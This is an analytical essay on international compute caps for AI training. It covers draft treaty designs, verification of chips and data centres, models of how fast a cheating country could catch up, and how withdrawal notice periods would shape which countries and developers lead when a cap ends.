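# How the way a compute cap ends affects which AI developers lead

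## What a compute cap holds in place, and four ways it can end

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. People who propose such caps mostly want to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every kind of mental work, until researchers know how to build it safely. The international agreements they have drafted centre on the United States and China because, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Geopolitics of AI*, those two countries are far ahead of everyone else. If a cap failed, the race would resume from each party's position at that time, which would depend partly on how the cap had failed.

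No such cap exists as of December 2026. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, but the official passages reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain no limit on compute. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two presidents agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

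### How a training cap would work

Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps a computer carries out while adjusting a model's parameters. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. A training cap limits the total FLOP for any one run.

A full treaty text exists in draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The draft treats training runs according to their size:

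- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP into "post-training", the further training of a finished model. Any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and may use only techniques from an approved list.
- A run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval.

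Developers have already trained models above this ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep running them but could not build successors on the same scale unless the agreement's technical body granted an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

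Inspectors can enforce a limit on runs only if they know where the chips are, so the draft also limits uninspected hardware. Nobody could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Parties would have 120 days to register and gather up every larger cluster. The 16-chip limit fits the training thresholds. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the size of a forbidden run.

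A looser design appeared in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls Plan A and offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also trace existing chips and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of these chips. Existing companies keep training models in the data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) dates the deal to 2029, a pause at about the level of top human experts to 2035, and a restart to 2040.

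Plan A limits AI capabilities more than it limits the number of chips. It calls for compute to grow during the deal and provides for undoing that growth if the deal fails. Each side could destroy or disable the other's new chips ("mutually assured compute destruction"), and each would fall back on a reserve sized in proportion to its pre-deal compute ("cold storage").

### What stops and what goes on changing

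A cap freezes large training runs. Most of the other things that would decide a renewed race can keep moving while it holds.

MIRI's draft lets factories keep making chips if inspectors track each one from the factory to a declared site. The governing council may, but need not, limit annual output to keep any party from stockpiling chips for a quick exit. Many authors call such an accumulation of chips a compute overhang. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that kept its data centres might build superintelligence soon after deciding to break the agreement, whereas if the world had dismantled its chips and chip factories, everyone might have a decade or more to react. They accept this risk because existing AI is useful and because a ban on chips would be harder to win support for.

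Algorithms improve too. On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years into a cap would produce about what 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP produced at the start. A single advance can also be large. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A cap with no research ban would therefore start to loosen immediately, so MIRI's draft bans research into better training methods. MIRI thinks inspectors could police the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That may be right, but interviews and whistleblowers give weaker assurance than a count of chips in a building.

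What a developer already had also matters. A company may hold a model that it trained before the cap and never released, in which case public rankings understate its position. It may keep its research team together on permitted work or let it break up. It can also collect data and plan a training run for the day the cap ends, and an inspector in a data centre would see little of this. Some of that preparation would breach MIRI's research ban, but much of it would not.

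A compute cap preserves the gap between finished models, while the means of closing or widening that gap keep changing. How the weaker party sees this depends on the cap's design. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Plan A is more hopeful, Astral Codex Ten reports, partly because China is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. These positions are compatible because a flat ban on large runs preserves the ranking on the day it takes effect, while a shared ceiling that rises slowly lets the follower catch up with a leader who is not allowed to exceed it.

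### The order of countries and companies today

If a cap took effect now, the United States would hold first place. According to Epoch AI's capability index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and the lead changing hands several times since early 2025.

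Epoch and Stanford disagree partly because they use different units, and a small difference in score can still take months to make up. They also disagree on substance, since Epoch shows no Chinese model at the frontier at any point, while Stanford shows the lead changing hands several times. A lag in months is the more useful measure for a race that stops and restarts, but Stanford's findings suggest that the leader on the day a cap takes effect could owe its place to release dates.

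The difference in compute is easier to see. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The total American share is at least this high, because the figure excludes all other American owners. The Chinese share is probably somewhat higher than Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips. American export controls help keep the difference wide. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that Chinese buyers can license, Bessent said in the interview that AsiaOne carried.

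Companies with better models do not always have more compute. Anthropic had the top model in Stanford's March 2026 comparison. Yet at the end of 2025 it had significantly less compute than OpenAI, whose data centres Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A compute cap binds companies through their governments. Under MIRI's draft, each party must stop every entity in its jurisdiction from exceeding the thresholds, so a law-abiding developer can restart only when its government allows it, however ready it may be. If the US government lifted the limits, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all restart on the same day. Their ranking would then depend on which of them had kept their models, staff and access to chips.

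They may not control that last item. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a government in a hurry would have a large reserve to redirect. It could give the chips to one favoured laboratory or merge several laboratories into a national project, and the old ranking of companies would then be a poor guide to the new one. Ownership can also be a misleading guide to who can use the compute. A company based in one country may build its data centres in another, as Epoch AI points out, and in a crisis the host government might not let the company use them.

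Other countries are far behind, though less so in models than in chips. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A country without a leading developer could start from one of these open models. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

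### Four endings

A cap could end in at least these ways:

- Discovered cheating: a compliant state, meaning one that is still keeping the cap, finds out that another party has a covert project, a hidden AI programme that breaches it.
- Announced withdrawal: a party declares that it is leaving, with or without a period of notice, and returns to large training runs in the open.
- Gradual erosion through loopholes: nobody breaks the rules or leaves. Developers get more and more out of what the rules permit, through exemptions, better algorithms or small clusters, until the cap no longer restrains them.
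- Agreed expiry: the parties lift the cap together, on a set date or once they have met set conditions.

MIRI's draft addresses all of these. Its inspections are meant to catch covert projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such methods do nothing to prevent an open violation, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action. They worry in particular about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry under the agreement's protection and then leaves. They would ban research partly because steady algorithmic progress would erode the cap. If it continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They also worry about a sudden breakthrough, which could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would show in advance that the agreement was becoming unstable. Their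 conditions for lifting the cap include several years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

Who starts ahead after each ending depends on how much warning time a compliant state has and how it responds. Warning time is the period between the state learning that the cap is failing and a rival gaining an advantage from the failure. In that time, the state may restart its own programme, punish the other side, destroy chips, or hesitate. The starting order is the ranking of countries and developers when large training runs resume. It is not a forecast of who finishes first, because a country with more chips can restart in second place and still win.

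Real agreements can end in several steps. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. A compute cap might end in a longer sequence: loopholes create suspicion, an inspection finds something ambiguous, and one government announces that it is leaving before anyone has proved that the other cheated. In that case, the useful warning would start with the loopholes, well before the announcement.

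Plan A includes an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within its first ten years, which is equivalent to a steady risk of about 7% a year. Another estimate gives about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties' hand. Both figures are judgments, since nobody has ever operated a compute cap, and nuclear treaties are few and only loosely comparable. They also can't be added together, because the exposure of a covert project might itself break the deal. Still, they suggest that the deal is more likely to break down for other reasons than to lose to a covert project.

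### A running example

A simple case makes it easier to compare the endings. The economist Li Gan built one to ask how long a pause between two rival powers could last. There is a leader and a follower, and the follower is six months behind. Both stop research that would make their AI more capable, and both carry on with safety research. Their compute keeps growing all the while, doubling every six months. If K₀ is the compute that a country has when the pause begins, then after t months it has

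K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6).

That comes to four times the original stock after one year, 16 times after two and 64 times after three.

Research does not speed up in proportion. In Gan's model the pace of progress is

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K),

where F is the capability of the country's best AI, φ(F) is the help that such AI gives to researchers, and x is the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable. F runs from 0, for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed, with half its compute in this research, covers the distance in 18 months. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the pace. Two countries that paused for two years would therefore restart from exactly the capability they had before, at four times the speed.

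The gap between the leader and the follower is the same size as it was, but it no longer represents six months of work. If the follower secretly returned to full speed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the halted leader. This catch-up time shrinks with every month that chips accumulate. It starts at twice the original lead because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Scher and colleagues don't account for this effect, and estimate that an American pause without a Chinese one would gain about six months.

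Gan presents these numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do. The lag and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan assumed the rate of compute growth. "Leader" and "follower" are generic roles in the model. Epoch's average lag of seven months may lead readers to think of the United States and China, but the example assumes that compute grows at the same rate in both countries, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

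## Discovered cheating: does the violator start ahead?

The best reason to think that a violator would start ahead is that its rivals keep to the compute cap until somebody discovers the cheating, perhaps many months after it began. If the violator had announced that it was withdrawing, they could have started exceeding the cap on the same day. Cheating in secret gives it a head start of unknown length.

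The length of the violator's head start depends on four dates: when the violation begins, when somebody outside the project picks up a first signal (such as a tip from an insider), when the compliant government accepts that the signal means a violation, and when that government restarts its own large training runs. The violator gains ground until the restart, so an early signal helps little if officials then argue about it for half a year.

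Gan groups these dates into two delays. The detection delay, D, runs from the violation to a finding that the government accepts. The implementation delay, ℓ, runs from the finding to the restart. A compliant leader stands still for D + ℓ months while its rival works, or until the agreed pause ends if that comes sooner. It restarts ahead only if this period is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. In 1989, American officials working out how to verify START, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

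### How long a cheating follower needs

A follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it takes over the leader's methods through publication, copying, hiring or theft, which economists call diffusion. Gan's formula for catch-up time keeps the two apart and uses four quantities:

- G is the gap in capability at the moment the leader halts.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research, in capability gained per month.
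- δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.
- u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

Once the leader has halted, the gap shrinks each month by a + δG(t), where G(t) is whatever gap remains after t months. Own research takes off the same amount every month. Diffusion takes off a share of what is left, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. Solving for the gap gives

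G(t) = (G + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G(t) is zero. That happens when e^(−δt) equals (a/δ) / (G + a/δ), which simplifies to 1/(1 + u). Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u).

Nobody has measured u. Gan works backwards to it from the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at a speed of a + δG, and its lag in months was G/(a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression in u alone:

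T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

The left side is 12/6, or 2, and a u of about 3.9 satisfies the equation. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u), or 80%, of the follower's progress at the start. δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.13, so diffusion closes roughly 13% of the remaining gap each month.

With these values, the follower closes 41% of the gap in the first three months, 69% in six and 87% in nine. The last 13% takes another three months. By then the follower has almost nothing left to copy and is moving at about a fifth of its original speed. A compliant leader that restarts after six months is still ahead, but it has lost more than two-thirds of its lead.

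The result depends on the lag, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion accounts for 94% of the follower's initial progress with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its AI improves and its chips accumulate. With the six-month lag, diffusion accounts for 81% of initial progress in that model, close to the simple formula's result.

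### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

Gan's more original argument is that a follower catches up faster if it starts cheating later in a pause. In his example, a country's potential research pace doubles every year as chips accumulate. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 faces the same gap as before but can do its own research twice as fast, or four times as fast if it starts at month 24. Diffusion doesn't speed up, because it depends only on the size of the gap.

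In the formula, doubling *a* halves *u* from 3.9 to about 1.95 and cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. Doubling *a* again cuts the catch-up time to 5.1 months. In the full model, catching up takes 8.61 months if the violation begins at month 12 and 5.74 months if it begins at month 24. An inspector who compared the two countries' best models would have seen no change during that time.

The compliant leader needs time to restart, so its response window is the catch-up time minus the restart time. If a restart takes two months, the window is 10 months at the start of the pause, about 6.6 months after one year and about 3.7 months after two years.

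A detection standard that works at first can therefore fail later in the same agreement. Suppose inspectors can expose a violation within ten months. If the follower cheats from the first day of the pause, the leader learns of it two months before the follower would catch up, and can still restart ahead if it acts quickly. If the follower starts cheating at month 12, it catches up in month 20.6, about six weeks before inspectors expose the violation in month 22. Gan concludes that a long agreement needs a detection standard that tightens as the pause goes on, an earlier scheduled restart, or some other safeguard.

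The window is shorter still against a follower with more chips. Gan's main follower does little research of its own. A follower six months behind the leader, with equal compute and copying nothing, would need only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current level, because it would have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. A follower with half the leader's compute has what the leader had six months ago, so it needs exactly six months.

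| Follower, six months behind | Catch-up time if cheating begins at once | If it begins at month 12 | If it begins at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, mostly diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months |
| Half the leader's compute, no diffusion | 6.0 months | 3.26 months | 1.71 months |
| Equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 months | 2.37 months | 1.22 months |

The two lower rows fall faster because all of the follower's progress there depends on its chips. Two years into a pause, a leader facing a follower with equal compute would lose its lead about five weeks after the cheating began. An inspection system that worked at that speed would be hard to design.

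All of this depends on the stock of chips growing during the pause. If an agreement also froze that stock, catch-up time would stay roughly the same. Neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A requires such a freeze, so catch-up time could shrink under both.

### What verification could reveal

The formula gives the time available to the compliant state. It is harder to say how much of that time detection would use up, because nobody has yet verified an agreement of this kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The people-based methods could start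 soon, though their effectiveness is unclear. The hardware methods could provide firmer evidence, but a determined state could probably get round them until researchers solve several technical problems.

Verification technology has progressed slowly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that the great majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development, although physical inspection could often stand in for missing technology. David (in Somerville) still judged the technical tools unready in his survey of 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. He wrote that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Cheating at a declared site would then be fairly easy to notice, since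 the site should not be running at all.

If declared data centres stay open for permitted work, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also worked on Plan A, propose that companies log how they use their compute and disclose the share that goes into making AI more capable. They argue that this basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to misreport. They think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

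Undeclared chips pose a different problem because inspectors must first find them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much public information reveals about who owns chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Governments with access to sales records and the right to inspect should be able to trace many more.

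Large sites are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on company statements and permits for data centres. But smaller sites are harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of the verification system. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain, which only a few companies control, instead of relying on spotting secret buildings.

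If tracking works, no new chips can reach a covert project once the agreement is in force, so the project's size depends on the chips it set aside beforehand. The first count of chips therefore matters a great deal, and it would start from flawed records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still getting there. Export controls are a weaker system than joint inspection of every chip factory, but they show that a government can miss a steady flow of chips for years, even while looking for it.

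The first signal of a hidden project may well come from a person. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find one, followed by intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, and international search warrants. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, having paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

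The record on detecting nuclear programmes is fairly encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), together with governments' own satellites and signals intelligence, with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. If AI systems do most of the research by the time a cap takes effect, as Scher expects they may, a covert project will also have fewer employees who might report it.

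A suspected violation still has to be confirmed. Intelligence agencies have identified undeclared military nuclear sites for the IAEA to investigate, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). In such cases the IAEA has to confirm the agency's suspicion, and the agency may not want to reveal how it knows. Governments can also be reluctant to demand inspections. As Scher notes, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, and no member has ever used this power.

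An agreement could shorten the argument by settling in advance what counts as proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate with inspectors could count as a violation. A suspicious government would then need to prove only the refusal. That could save months, and in Gan's example a few weeks determine who is ahead at the restart.

### The case for a slow and distant violator

Plan A reaches a much less alarming conclusion by starting from how much compute a cheater could physically hide. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. It estimates that China could then hide about 0.5% of the world's AI compute (median, with an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4%) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It suggests that an American covert project could probably hide a similar share, though it examines that case less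 closely.

In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the half that goes into AI research. Astral Codex Ten supposes that a cheating government holds all of the 1.5% of chips that the planners do not expect to trace. This is a worst case, just above the top of the planners' range, while 0.5% is their middle estimate. Some untraced chips would presumably be broken, lost, or owned by small holders with no connection to any covert project. Even in the worst case, the planners calculate that the project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research make very rapid progress.

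Readers of Plan A have found it hard to believe that a covert project would need ten years to reach superintelligence. When the pause began, the scenario's leading developers would have been only about a year away at racing speed, and Plan A would publish nearly all AI research. The planners reply that progress depends heavily on compute, and that the project would have very little.

Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a project with one two-hundredth of the world's AI research compute would work at about one-fourteenth of the world's pace. It would need about 14 years to do what the world could do in one year at full speed, if it copied nothing and its stock of chips stayed the same. The stock might shrink, since chips may last only about five years in heavy use and the project could not easily replace them. The planners' figure is therefore consistent with their assumption about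 chips, but its weak point is how it treats copying.

### A whole national programme or a sliver of one

Gan and Plan A disagree mainly because they assume secret efforts of very different sizes. Gan's follower returns its entire national programme to full speed, and its stock of chips keeps growing. Plan A's covert project has only the small share of the country's chips that escaped the first count, and its supply has been cut off.

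Of these two violators, the whole national programme would be easier to catch, because it needs the country's large data centres, where foreign inspectors sit under both Plan A and MIRI's draft. The violator would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would immediately warn the other side. A programme of that size probably could not stay secret for ten months under close inspection, though it might under a cap that relied on national self-reporting. Gan's short catch-up times are a good guide to the danger of a badly verified cap, and Plan A's long ones are a good guide to the danger that remains after thorough verification.

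A 6% error in audited compute, the level that Dean and Larsen hope to reach, is several times larger than the planners' median estimate of hidden chips. A violator could not count on exploiting all of that error, but if it did, the square-root rule implies that it could work at about a quarter of full pace. Misuse of declared chips may therefore threaten the starting order more than secret data centres do, even though secret data centres get more attention.

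However, chips explain less of the disagreement than these sizes suggest. Gan fitted his follower to a 12-month catch-up time, which requires the follower's own research to match only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, or about 13% of the leader's pace. Plan A's project would manage one-fourteenth of the leader's pace, or about 7%, which is roughly half as much. Halving a in the formula doubles u to 7.8 and raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. So if Plan A's project could copy the leader as freely as Gan's country-sized follower can, it would reach the frozen frontier only about four months later.

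I think the answer depends mainly on whether it could do so. In Gan's model, diffusion depends only on the gap between leader and follower, so a follower with hardly any chips can absorb the leader's methods as quickly as one with millions. Plan A assumes that about half of all progress comes from training compute, which nobody can copy. It estimates that 38% of total progress would leak to covert projects in a usable form if research were fully public, 24% if auditors filtered what came out, and 7% under the strictest secrecy. It also proposes that permitted projects advance mainly by adding chips, which would leave fewer new methods to leak.

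Plan A's assumption seems better for a small project, because a published method for training a frontier model is of limited use to a team that cannot afford the training run. Gan's assumption fits a large country that already has the data centres. Neither assumption would hold if the violator stole a finished model, since it would then reach the frontier without training anything.

The two estimates also use different endpoints. Gan's follower only has to pass the point where the leader stopped, while Plan A's project has to reach an intelligence explosion. Gan's endpoint is the relevant one for deciding who leads at the restart. A violator can lead on that day and still have most of the way to go to an intelligence explosion, against rivals with far more compute. Plan A's ten-year estimate therefore bears on whether a covert project could win outright, and it overstates how long the leader's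 position at the restart is safe.

### When the leader cheats, and when discovery comes late

The leader can also cheat. It has no gap to close, so even the first month of secret work extends its lead. But it has nobody to copy, so all its progress has to come from its own research. The compliant follower still starts second however long the cheating lasts, but it is harmed because the gap keeps growing.

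Gan measures that danger by asking how long a cheating leader needs to build a decisive lead. Let Δ (capital delta) be the size of such a lead, in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. If research pace doubles every year, and the leader starts cheating d months into the pause, it needs

12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(d/12)) months.

If 12 months of progress is decisive, the leader needs 12 months when it cheats from the start, 7.02 when it begins at month 12 and 3.86 when it begins at month 24. For the two later starts, that is less time than Gan's main follower would need to catch up. If the leader must complete the 18 months of progress in Gan's example, it needs 18, 11.24 and 6.52 months respectively. These figures are less firmly grounded than the follower's catch-up time because nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, while the follower has a visible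 target.

If two countries have equal capability, the one that cheats takes the lead on its first day of useful work. No inspection system could prevent that, but a lead of a few days would hardly matter.

The date of discovery matters most when the violator is a follower with a large programme. In the main example, if the finding were accepted after three months and the restart came one month later, the leader would still be ahead, with just under half of its original margin. If the finding were accepted after a year, the leader would fall to second. Discovering a small covert project, whether early or late, would usually leave the order of countries unchanged, unless the project had stolen a finished model or copied far more than Plan A considers possible.

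The ranking of companies would change mainly in the violator's own country. A covert project would probably draw its staff and starting model from one or two established developers, which would end up ahead of domestic rivals that had kept the rules. In the compliant country, no developer would have advanced during that period, so exposing a foreign project would not by itself change their order.

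## Announced withdrawal: does the best-prepared state start ahead?

A state that openly withdraws from a compute cap tells its rivals when it will be free to resume large training runs, so they can plan to resume on the same day. It gives up the months of undetected work that make cheating dangerous. Its one remaining advantage is that it knew about its decision first and may have spent a long time preparing. How much that preparation helps depends mainly on how long the notice period is and whether the remaining parties are legally free to respond.

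### How a state lawfully leaves a treaty

Most arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause. The usual wording lets a party leave, after giving notice, if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the government from developing defences against terrorists and rogue states. The clause gave Russia no power to reject that reason.

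Notice periods for leaving a treaty vary widely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed the exit terms of earlier treaties as possible models for a compute cap. START required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, required two years. Scher and colleagues also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days, and the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a year.

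The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement whose text the FCDO (1980), Britain's foreign ministry, publishes. Three articles cover most of the ways a state might leave a compute cap:

- Article 54 lets a party withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least 12 months' notice.
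- Article 62 lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do.

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would probably not help a state to leave a cap that had no exit clause. According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), one of the lawyers who drafted the rules listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. The other drafters could not agree on the list and settled for vaguer wording. A state that ignores the exit rules remains a party and may be in breach, but this has not always deterred governments. The United States once left a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, although Article 56 requires a year's notice. It has never ratified the Convention, and whether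 Article 56 binds every state as customary law is an open question.

The number of parties to the treaty also affects when each state can restart. Helfer explains that a bilateral treaty ends for both sides when either leaves, but a multilateral treaty normally stays in force for everyone else. If the cap were a treaty between the United States and China alone, one side's notice would give both the same restart date. Under a wider treaty, a compliant state that wanted to restart would have to give its own notice, and every week it spent deciding would delay its restart by a week. It could avoid that delay by giving notice on the same day as the other state. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so giving notice would not commit the state to withdrawing.

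### Twelve months' notice or four

MIRI's draft agreement makes leaving very unattractive. It has no end date, and a party that cites extraordinary events to withdraw must give 12 months' notice. During that year, the party must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or send them abroad to places controlled by bodies the governing council approves. Once it has left, the other parties may still act against its AI projects, by force if nothing else works.

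Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for these conditions in earlier withdrawal clauses. They also describe stricter options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches to shut off each other's clusters permanently. Chips could require a licence that several countries must keep renewing. Important data centres could be located in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew.

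A state that obeyed MIRI's terms would reach the end of its notice period without any large clusters, so it could not start ahead of anyone. But the terms require the most from a state that has already decided to abandon the agreement. A compliant state that gave matching notice would also have to surrender its chips, so the draft provides no lawful way to respond to a withdrawal by withdrawing and racing. The remaining parties would have to stop the departing state or raise the training limits for everyone. Either the United States or China could veto higher limits in the governing council, and a withdrawing member would presumably keep its seat until its notice ran out.

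Finke recommends four months' notice because of a different danger, which is that a state outside the agreement could catch up with the leading signatories. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that some non-signatories have a modest ability to develop AI, and that no signatory can remotely shut down another's chips. In this scenario, a non-signatory that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. When the data centre is ready, that state will be roughly level with the leading signatories, because the cap has held them at the same limit. The leading signatories therefore need to be free to exceed the limit by then.

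The recommended four-month notice period is based on how quickly an outsider could build. Using Epoch AI's data, Finke puts the fastest completed frontier data-centre project at around four months and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one at 12 months. A signatory that gave notice when the outsider began construction would be free of the agreement after four months, about the earliest the outsider could finish. Among 86 international agreements that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile, so most require longer notice.

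Four months is therefore an estimate of how long a signatory can safely wait when an outsider threatens it, not of how much warning signatories need from one another. The usual case for long notice is about warning between signatories. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that a right to leave insures each member against changed circumstances, while a long wait makes sudden opportunistic exits less likely. Under a compute cap, a long wait would also leave every signatory exposed to an outsider that had no obligation to give notice.

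Build times are also a weak basis for a permanent rule. Finke sets the limit at roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run, but MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far lower. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about 12 days. The cluster would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices and could go into an existing building. An outsider could then reach MIRI's limit within weeks of obtaining the chips, so four months' notice would be too long. Finke acknowledges that build times could fall, particularly if the agreement restricts small data centres, and that reliable monitoring of outsiders' chips would change the calculation.

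If every capable state had signed the agreement, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because earlier uses of such clauses were controversial. A party could then leave only with the others' consent or by relying on a contested legal argument. That might keep a hesitant government in the agreement, but a determined one would probably leave anyway, without the warning that a notice period gives its rivals.

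### Preparing lawfully during the notice period

A state that has given notice of withdrawal must still obey the cap on training runs, but that cap leaves most preparation legal. The state can recruit researchers, clean data, test its training code on small runs, sign power contracts, and put up buildings. If the treaty allows chip production, it can also keep adding chips at declared sites. MIRI's research ban would forbid some of this work, and its rule on removing chips would make much of the rest pointless. Finke's proposed terms include neither the ban nor the removal rule.

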